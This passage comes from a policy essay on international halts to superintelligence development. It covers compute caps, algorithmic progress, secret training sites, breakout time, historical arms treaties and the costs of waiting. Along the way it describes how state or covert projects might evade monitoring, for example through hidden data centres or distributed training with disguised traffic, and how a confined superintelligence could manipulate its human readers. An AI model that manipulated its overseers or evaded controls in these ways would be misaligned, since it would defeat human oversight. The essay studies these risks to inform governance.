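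These provisions are weakest between the two main members. An inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil. If one did, the other would have to rely on its spies and satellites. It could hardly bomb a nuclear power's data centres, so the threat of force is credible mainly against weaker states.

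### How a computing limit decays

Like any fixed limit on computing, the 10²⁴ cap would weaken as methods improved. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, by an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI. That is 500 times the cap. Once better methods have made training 500 times more efficient, a developer could match Grok 4 without exceeding the cap. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, this takes

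years = ln 500 / ln *g*

Scher and colleagues use a rate of progress of 3× a year, at which the cap would last just under six years. At 1.3× a year, it would last about 24. For the cap to last 20 years by this measure, progress would have to stay below about 1.36× a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A run at the cap (10²⁴) matches Grok 4 after | A run too small to monitor (10²²) matches Grok 4 after |
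|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 24 years | 41 years |
| 2× | 9 years | 16 years |
| 3× | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

Governments could respond by lowering the cap. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and wanted governments to review it at least once a year. Lowering the cap could work for a few years. But if methods became 3× more efficient each year, governments would have to cut the cap to a third of its level each year to keep it equally strict. After about eight years, it would forbid what a good gaming computer can do in a month. After 20 years, it would be about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which a single H100 performs in a third of a second. Methods probably can't improve that much, but the cap would be unenforceable long before they stopped improving.

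The comparison with Grok 4 only illustrates how the cap weakens as methods improve. Grok 4 can't overpower humanity, and nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take. If it would take 10²⁹ FLOP with 2025 methods, a training run at the cap would be enough after about 10 years if methods improved 3× a year, or 44 years if they improved 1.3× a year. For the cap to last 20 years, progress would have to stay below about 1.8× a year.

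Existing models also remain in use during the halt, so a developer who matched Grok 4 in 2031 would have nothing more capable than what people already had. The danger begins when capped runs produce models more capable than those that predate the halt, and that may take longer than the table suggests. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, cautions that progress may reduce the computing needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier.

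### How fast methods improve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the error bars on published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.1× to 300×. The essay's own best estimate is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

The 3× figure comes from data for 2012 to 2023 and mostly describes pre-training, the first stage of training a model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and estimates 16× to 60× a year. A commenter on that paper thought 16× to 26× was a reasonable or slightly high estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given test score falls, but that it overstated the progress in methods.

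If efficiency improved 10× a year, a training run at the cap would match Grok 4 in under three years. A 20-year halt therefore depends on the research ban. To last that long, the ban could allow at most 5.7 years' worth of progress at the 3× rate, or 2.7 years' worth at 10×. A few big discoveries could use up that allowance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Three discoveries of that size would multiply efficiency by 373.

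A cap on computing might itself slow the improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, at different sizes. Epoch AI reports that the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, so this figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. If it does hold, much of the measured progress may come from using a few good ideas at ever larger sizes, and a developer who can't go above 10²⁴ FLOP would miss the later gains. The paper concludes that if most gains work this way, limits on computing may substantially slow progress.

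*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a similar pattern in a small model. Methods that depend on large-scale computing didn't improve the model or made it slightly worse, while others helped at every size. The most important advances tended to depend on scale, though not all did. Estimates that ignore this difference could be misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that gains are the same at every size, and leaves the question of whether they differ to later work.

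Researchers also need computing power to discover new methods, but often not much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would have been possible with no more than 8 H100 chips, and MIRI's agreement lets anyone own twice that many without monitoring. He concluded that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

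The dependence on scale might be a result of the race. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they kept making their runs larger. Under a cap, they would have strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs. So progress would probably be slower during a halt than in recent years, but nobody has shown that it would fall below 1.36× a year.

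Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the recent gain to better data, including text that stronger models write to train weaker ones. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computing. During a halt, people could use existing models in this way to train others that are nearly as good with less computing. This would make the cap less effective at preventing new models about as capable as existing ones, but it would help less in building more capable ones.

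### Methods that need little computing

A completely new approach to AI might need only ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not be robust to this. They point out that current models need far more data than people do to learn, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. The agreement lets governments extend the research ban to other approaches, such as imitating the brain, but a few people doing such research on common hardware would be very hard to find.

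AI systems that do research are a more immediate problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement, they thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so it seemed safe to leave them running. A year later OpenAI announced its automated research intern, and leaving existing models running already looks like a dated part of the agreement. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. Inspectors would then have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

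### Secret projects and sudden withdrawal

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a small city and show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which would mean many chips are already missing from official records.

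At the assumed training speeds, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 19 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and one with 1,000 would need 16 years. A small secret project therefore isn't much of a threat at first. But if training became ten times more efficient, 1,000 chips could achieve the same result in about 19 months, at a site that inspectors might well miss. That tenfold gain would take about two years if efficiency improved 3× a year, and almost nine at 1.3×.

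Someone could also train a model on many small groups of chips linked over the internet, with each group within the legal limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored chips, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a competent adversary might disguise that traffic.

Inspectors would have to find a secret project before it succeeded. A developer might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train an advanced model, but could then run it on a few. Its weights might take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett points out that a state may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. He considers creating a dangerous model, like progress in methods, almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could more easily recover from a quarrel over inspections.

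A state could also break the agreement openly. The time it would then need to build the forbidden system, called its breakout time, could be short because the agreement leaves large data centres running. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months, much less than the 12 months' notice a country has to give before leaving. Building a superintelligence would presumably take longer, because the country would first have to work out how.

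Scher and colleagues accept that breakout could be fast, but they think good monitoring and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. For more protection without dismantling anything, the United States and China could instead install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them. These measures would lengthen the breakout time, but each government would have to give a rival power over an important part of its economy.

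### Thirty years of governments

An agreement signed by one American president would have to survive seven or eight presidential elections in thirty years. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% risk in each four-year term that either the United States or China leaves. The agreement would then have a 68% chance of lasting thirty years. If the risk were 10% a term, that chance would fall to 45%. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay at about 1.4% a term.

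Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of their book's online supplement, that leaders who understand the danger would have no reason to leave a ban. They say North Korea built nuclear weapons despite international opposition, but hasn't used them because its leaders don't want to die. A leader who disagreed about the danger would still face a coalition of powerful states prepared to use force.

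This reply works only if leaders are almost certain that superintelligence would kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to try building it if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and argue that this is enough to justify the agreement. It may be enough to get a treaty signed, but a halt would be much more fragile if the leaders supporting it believed the risk was 10% than if they were almost certain they would die.

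A successful halt would also make the danger harder to believe in. The officials who negotiated it might remember AI agents attacking companies, but their successors in 2050 would have lived for over twenty years with tame systems and no catastrophe. Companies would keep telling them how much money the ban was costing and how much medicine it was holding back. The review conferences every three years could help if scientists used them to demonstrate what had gone wrong with AI before the halt and what they still couldn't explain.

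### A sudden jump at the end

Computing power and knowledge could accumulate during a halt, creating an "overhang" that causes a sudden jump in AI capability when the halt ends. Suppose, using invented figures, that methods improve by 1.3× a year for 20 years and the world's stock of AI computing power grows tenfold. Counting both gains, the largest possible training run would effectively be about 1,900 times as large as when the halt began. A developer who used all of that at once would skip the intermediate systems that people might have learned from.

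MIRI's agreement would reduce the overhang by banning research into better methods and better chips, and its council could limit how many chips factories make. Governments could also raise the cap gradually. If they tripled it every year, a 1,900-fold increase would take about seven years. But a gradual increase requires a planned ending. If the agreement collapsed because one country left, the others would probably use everything they had immediately.

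Methods that help only large models make an overhang harder to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that such a method can look modest in a small experiment. Inspectors who tested only models below the cap might therefore think little had changed, and discover the gain only when somebody trained a large model again.

### How long the halt has to hold

MIRI acknowledges that the barriers it proposes would not last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that even studying existing models could undermine a halt, because researchers would probably learn how to build much more efficient AI long before they learned how to align it. If that is right, some of the research a halt is meant to allow would also shorten it, and governments might have to keep the results secret.

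The halt has to last only until people have a safe way to end it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years might well be enough. The fast schedule for enhanced children takes 38 years. Algorithmic efficiency would have to grow by less than 1.18× a year on average to keep a training run at the cap below Grok 4's level for that long. The slow schedule takes 61 years, which lowers the limit to about 1.11×. A research ban that slowed progress enough for ControlAI's twenty-year halt might therefore fail long before the enhanced researchers MIRI prefers were ready.

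### What earlier restraints achieved

Governments and scientists have restrained dangerous or unwelcome technologies before, with mixed results:

| Restraint | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force since 1970, extended indefinitely in 1995 | 191 parties, but several more countries built nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
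| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 to 1975 | Scientists resumed under safety rules |
| Limits on human cloning | Since the late 1990s | No confirmed birth of a cloned person |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 to 1936 | Five navies limited their battleships until Japan left |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the model for much of MIRI's agreement. The annotated draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the NPT's failures: India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. South Africa also built some before it joined, and later dismantled them. Israel probably had its first weapon before the NPT took effect in 1970, which leaves about four new nuclear powers in the 56 years since. If failures of an AI halt came at the same rate, the chance of thirty years without one would be about 12%.

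The world survived those four failures, but it might not survive one superintelligence. Bomb-makers also need enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas the computing power needed to build an AI of a given ability keeps falling. And the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, while an AI halt would require even the two leading powers to stop. The failure rate may still be too pessimistic for AI, because most of the new nuclear powers had never joined the treaty and no coalition was ready to use force against them.

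The Biological Weapons Convention shows how much a great power can hide. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme that violated it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the real cause only in 1992. But the convention had no inspectors, and a large data centre is much easier to recognise than a germ laboratory. The comparison is more worrying for the research ban, because people can improve an algorithm in any office.

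The pause on recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genes from different organisms, is encouraging evidence that scientists can restrain their own work. It supports a short pause with clear exit conditions, but it is little evidence that a halt could hold for decades. Leading biologists called for the pause in July 1974. At the Asilomar conference seven months later, they agreed on rules that let most of the work go on and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. Few laboratories were involved, no large industry depended on the work, and biologists could learn about the risks through small, contained experiments.

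Limits on human cloning have lasted almost thirty years, about as long as the halts Yudkowsky first had in mind, without a binding worldwide treaty. Many countries banned human cloning after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and the United Nations adopted a declaration against it in 2005. However, hardly anyone wants a cloned child, and a country gains no power by producing one. The technique has also kept improving, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys. A single cloned baby would not endanger the rest of the world, so these limits can succeed without being perfect.

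The naval treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for a numerical cap on computing. Scher and colleagues cite it because it set limits below what the navies already had, so they had to scrap ships. The navies then competed in building cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, much as AI developers under a computing cap would turn to better methods. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later. The comparison no longer holds if leaders believe that a superintelligence would kill its owners too, because Japan's battleships posed no such danger to Japan.

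## Halts meant to be permanent, and the costs of a long wait

Some advocates of a halt want it to be permanent. "A pause is not enough," Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). "It has to be a permanent ban." He would still allow narrow AI, even if it were superhuman at a task such as curing a particular disease. Critics of a long halt fear that governments would never lift it, or that too many people would die before it ended.

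### Whether control is impossible

Yampolskiy argues first that engineers can't test a superintelligence the way they test ordinary software. They can test a program that books flights because it is easy to list what could go wrong, such as a departure after the date the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does new physics, because nobody can foresee what it will invent. He adds that people can't check its reasoning either. Researchers may find that one part of a neural network responds to faces, but they learn little from this about how the whole network reaches a decision. Locking the system up would only delay the danger, because people have to read its answers to get any use out of it, and it could use those answers to manipulate them.

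Yampolskiy points out that humans aren't safe either, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. Society copes because people are roughly equal in intelligence, so a group can restrain one person. A group could not restrain something far more intelligent than everybody combined. Developers would need a system that never made a fatal mistake, however much it improved itself and whoever attacked it. Yampolskiy calls this a "perpetual safety machine" and thinks it is as impossible as perpetual motion. He had already concluded in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can hope at best for "Safer AI", which is not safe enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

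However, a result about AI systems in general doesn't rule out building a particular one that is safe. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but anyone can write a program that counts to ten and prove that it stops. Developers could likewise try to design a superintelligence together with a proof that, for example, people can always shut it down, even if no method can verify every possible superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) hopes, like Miotti, to extend formal verification to such systems, and expects AI tools for writing proofs to help. A safe superintelligence may be possible, but nobody has shown that anyone could build one, since nobody can yet specify good behaviour precisely enough to prove that a system will follow it.

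The comparison with perpetual motion also assumes that the risk of a fatal mistake doesn't fall quickly. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. But if it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all future time would be just under 2%. An aligned superintelligence might reduce the risk this way by finding and correcting its own faults.

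Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". Hunt quotes him in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Yampolskiy himself told Hunt that research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Anyone who believes this has an excellent reason to want a halt, but the estimate is very pessimistic and doesn't prove that such AI is impossible.

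Yampolskiy also makes a more modest demand, quoted in SciTechDaily, that researchers show the control problem is solvable before they try to build a controlled AI. This is reasonable if people have only one chance, but it supports a halt that would end once researchers had shown this. Yampolskiy seemed to accept this in another interview, where he asked for a pause until somebody solves control and added that, if he is right, the pause will become a permanent ban.

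Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that "not doing things is very easy". That is true for one person, but a permanent ban would require every government and every programmer to refrain forever, while better methods kept making superintelligence easier to build. By his standard, such a ban would also be a perpetual safety machine. It could still be worth having if it lasted a century, but defending it on those grounds means accepting imperfect safeguards, and he rejects that argument when developers make it about AI.

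### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre wants to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and also cap how fast a finished system may run. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers were not at fault. Companies could still build "Tool AI", which people can control because it lacks at least one of these properties or has them only to a limited degree.

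Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* would let humanity end the halt, although its title sounds permanent. He would first require a deep scientific understanding of AI, "strong safety guarantees" and a meaningful global discussion. He uses "guarantee" to mean a number for the probability that something will happen, and a reason to believe the number. Once these conditions were met, people might build an AGI they could control, or decide that machines would run the world better and treat them well.

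He doesn't say how low the probability of disaster must be or who would decide that the discussion had been meaningful. He also calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable". If he is right, people could end the halt only by choosing to trust superintelligence, and they might never agree to do that. Still, he proposes an open-ended halt, not a permanent ban.

### Time for philosophy

Some philosophers see a reason for patience even if researchers solve alignment. A superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted could still ruin the future if those people wanted the wrong things, and the mistake might be permanent.

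In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would take as long as necessary to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill once suggested that this might take a million years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he treats the long reflection as an ideal to approximate and doubts that it will happen. Neither philosopher proposes the long reflection as a halt to AI. Ord's would begin after the danger had passed, and people could use advanced AI to help with it.

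Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophical problems that AI raises, worries that AI will speed up technology much more than philosophy. Developers can train an AI to write good code because they can test the code by running it. Nobody has a comparable test for a theory of ethics, so an AI trained on people's approval might learn to produce philosophy that is persuasive but wrong. Dai has gone further than Ord or MacAskill by supporting a pause or stop to AI development. It is unclear from his argument how long the stop should last, since philosophers have disagreed about ethics for more than two thousand years. To end such a halt, people would need either a way to recognise good philosophy or a way to avoid irreversible decisions while they still disagreed.

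MIRI wants to avoid a permanent ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be "a poor choice" for humanity to stay at its present level for ever. They think humanity's descendants deserve to become whatever they wish and to build a civilisation among the stars, and they reject the idea that humanity must either race ahead with AI or fade out on one planet. MIRI could therefore support the same treaty as Yampolskiy in 2027, but would consider it a tragedy if the treaty were still in force in 2200, an outcome he would count as a success.

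### A ban that outlasts its reasons

In 2023 one critic of a long pause estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through open-ended restrictions. One of the critic's examples was Germany, which suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and then decided to close all its reactors. The last shut down in 2023. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had only recently postponed the closures, which weakens the example.

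A halt on AI could similarly last longer than intended. If governments demanded proof that a new system wasn't hiding its intentions, researchers might be unable to provide it for decades, even if the system was safe. Overhang would also build up, so ending the halt would look more dangerous the longer it lasted, and officials could use this as a reason to extend it again.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds a psychological reason why a halt might never end. Officials might keep postponing the date for lifting it, just as a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water may keep putting it off because the discomfort is immediate. Few officials would be very old or very ill, so most could wait at little personal risk, and by the time they couldn't, younger officials would have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent such endless delay in most cases,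 but he is less confident about an international body with wide discretion over timing. MIRI's proposed Executive Council would be such a body.

A long-lasting ban isn't necessarily a mistake. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, and hardly anyone wants to resume them. If nobody had learned to align a superintelligence after fifty years, MIRI would want the halt to continue. The critics' worry is justified only if researchers have a method that works and governments still refuse to lift the ban. Under the Superintelligence Statement, voters could keep the ban in place in that situation by withholding their support.

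### What waiting costs the living

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre argues that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas a mistake could kill them all. This is true of a wait of a few years, but Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That makes 62 million a year, or nearly 2.5 billion over forty years.

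Bostrom counts only the lives of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they would live about another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, remaining life expectancy becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%.

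That calculation compares an immediate launch with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while research makes superintelligence safer, and finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. He expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists and researchers can study it. He therefore advises reaching AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that this analysis doesn't settle policy by itself.

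The 97% figure depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. People who are very pessimistic about AI can accept Bostrom's method and still want a long halt. If the risk of extinction started at 95% and research removed a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under his formula would be about 21 years, even counting only people alive today.

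The recommended wait also depends heavily on how many people would die in the meantime and on whose lives count. Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and that research removes a tenth of what remains each year (both figures are invented):

| What the calculation counts | Best time to wait |
|---|---|
| People now alive, if 2.5% of them die each year | 8 months |
| People now alive, if 0.8% of them die each year | 11 years |
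| Humanity's long-term survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 29 years |
| Humanity's long-term survival, with a 0.01% yearly risk from other causes | 51 years |

The 2.5% rate Bostrom uses follows from his simplifying assumption that everyone has the same yearly risk of death, whatever their age. But most people now alive are young enough to be in little danger for decades, and 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. That rate would rise as the same people grew older, so 11 years is somewhat too long, but it is much more accurate than 8 months.

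Counting future generations makes a bigger difference. If their existence matters as much as the lives of people today, the aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as research lowers the risk from AI faster than other dangers accumulate. Bostrom himself argued for this view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), calculating that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The new paper leaves future generations to later work.

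Some people reject the 2003 view because it treats people alive now as replaceable. A parent with cancer has a reasonable complaint against a policy that lets her die for the sake of people who may never exist. Bostrom also notes that old, sick or poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. But it would be strange to give future generations no weight in a decision that could prevent them from existing. Anyone who gives them substantial weight should wait much longer than Bostrom's paper recommends, provided research keeps making superintelligence safer. If the research stalls, further waiting achieves nothing on either view.

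Narrow AI could also reduce what people lose by waiting. Bostrom imagines a case in which people become confident that the rate of ageing will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. MIRI and Aguirre would let work on narrow medical AI continue. Aguirre admits that cures would still come more slowly than with superintelligence, and calls this "a real cost". He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought models of GPT-4's generation were already enough for 20 or 30 years of economic growth.

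### Other catastrophes during the wait

Humanity could also die out during a halt from causes unrelated to superintelligence. Bostrom argues that advanced AI could have helped prevent some of these disasters, for example by countering new biological weapons or coordinating efforts to avoid war.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* give a rough idea of how much this matters. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. His figures for everything except AI add up to about 9%, or roughly 0.1% a year, which is the higher of the two rates for other causes in the table. Over a forty-year halt, that comes to nearly 4%. If superintelligence would otherwise have removed all these dangers at once, the halt would have to lower the risk from AI by about four percentage points to offset this. A forty-year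 halt that only halved the risk from AI would therefore have little net benefit if that risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, but a large one if AI has a 50% chance of causing extinction.

This calculation probably favors superintelligence too much. While trying to build it, companies might create AI that makes biological weapons easier to design, and a government might go to war to stop a rival from building it first. A halt would reduce both dangers, but Bostrom points out that it could also create others. It might cause a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources, or governments might exempt their armed forces from the halt and push AI research towards weapons.

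### Enforcement and authoritarian rule

Bostrom lists a turn to totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire. Governments would have to build a strong system of control to enforce the pause, and they might keep or misuse that system. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagined how far surveillance could go if ordinary people could easily destroy civilisation. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers would watch the recordings whenever a computer flagged something suspicious.

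Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse parts of MIRI's agreement, including central control of AI chips, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and others would have few ways to stop them from keeping power permanently. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of some nuclear research.

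The comparison is fair in that a tyrant with an aligned superintelligence would be much harder to remove than an overzealous inspector. But such a tyrant could arise only if somebody succeeds at alignment, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely on the present course. Their main reason for accepting the inspectors must therefore be the risk of extinction. Governments could also try less drastic ways to prevent a company from seizing power, such as public oversight of its models.

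The number of people under surveillance would depend on how long the halt lasted. At first inspectors could concentrate on data centres, chip factories and the researchers with the relevant skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Aguirre thinks a handful of chip companies could do most of the checking without access to anyone's data. But if methods kept improving, home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those is "certainly not morally desirable", and they doubt it is even possible. This is one of their reasons for restricting research, but governments would have to watch what people study and publish to enforce that restriction.

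A forty-year treaty might never need to control what people do in their homes if research into better methods slowed enough, but a permanent ban would almost certainly have to. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that holding humanity at its present level forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Yampolskiy's ban would also have to last forever, and his remark that not doing things is easy doesn't explain how governments could enforce it without such control.
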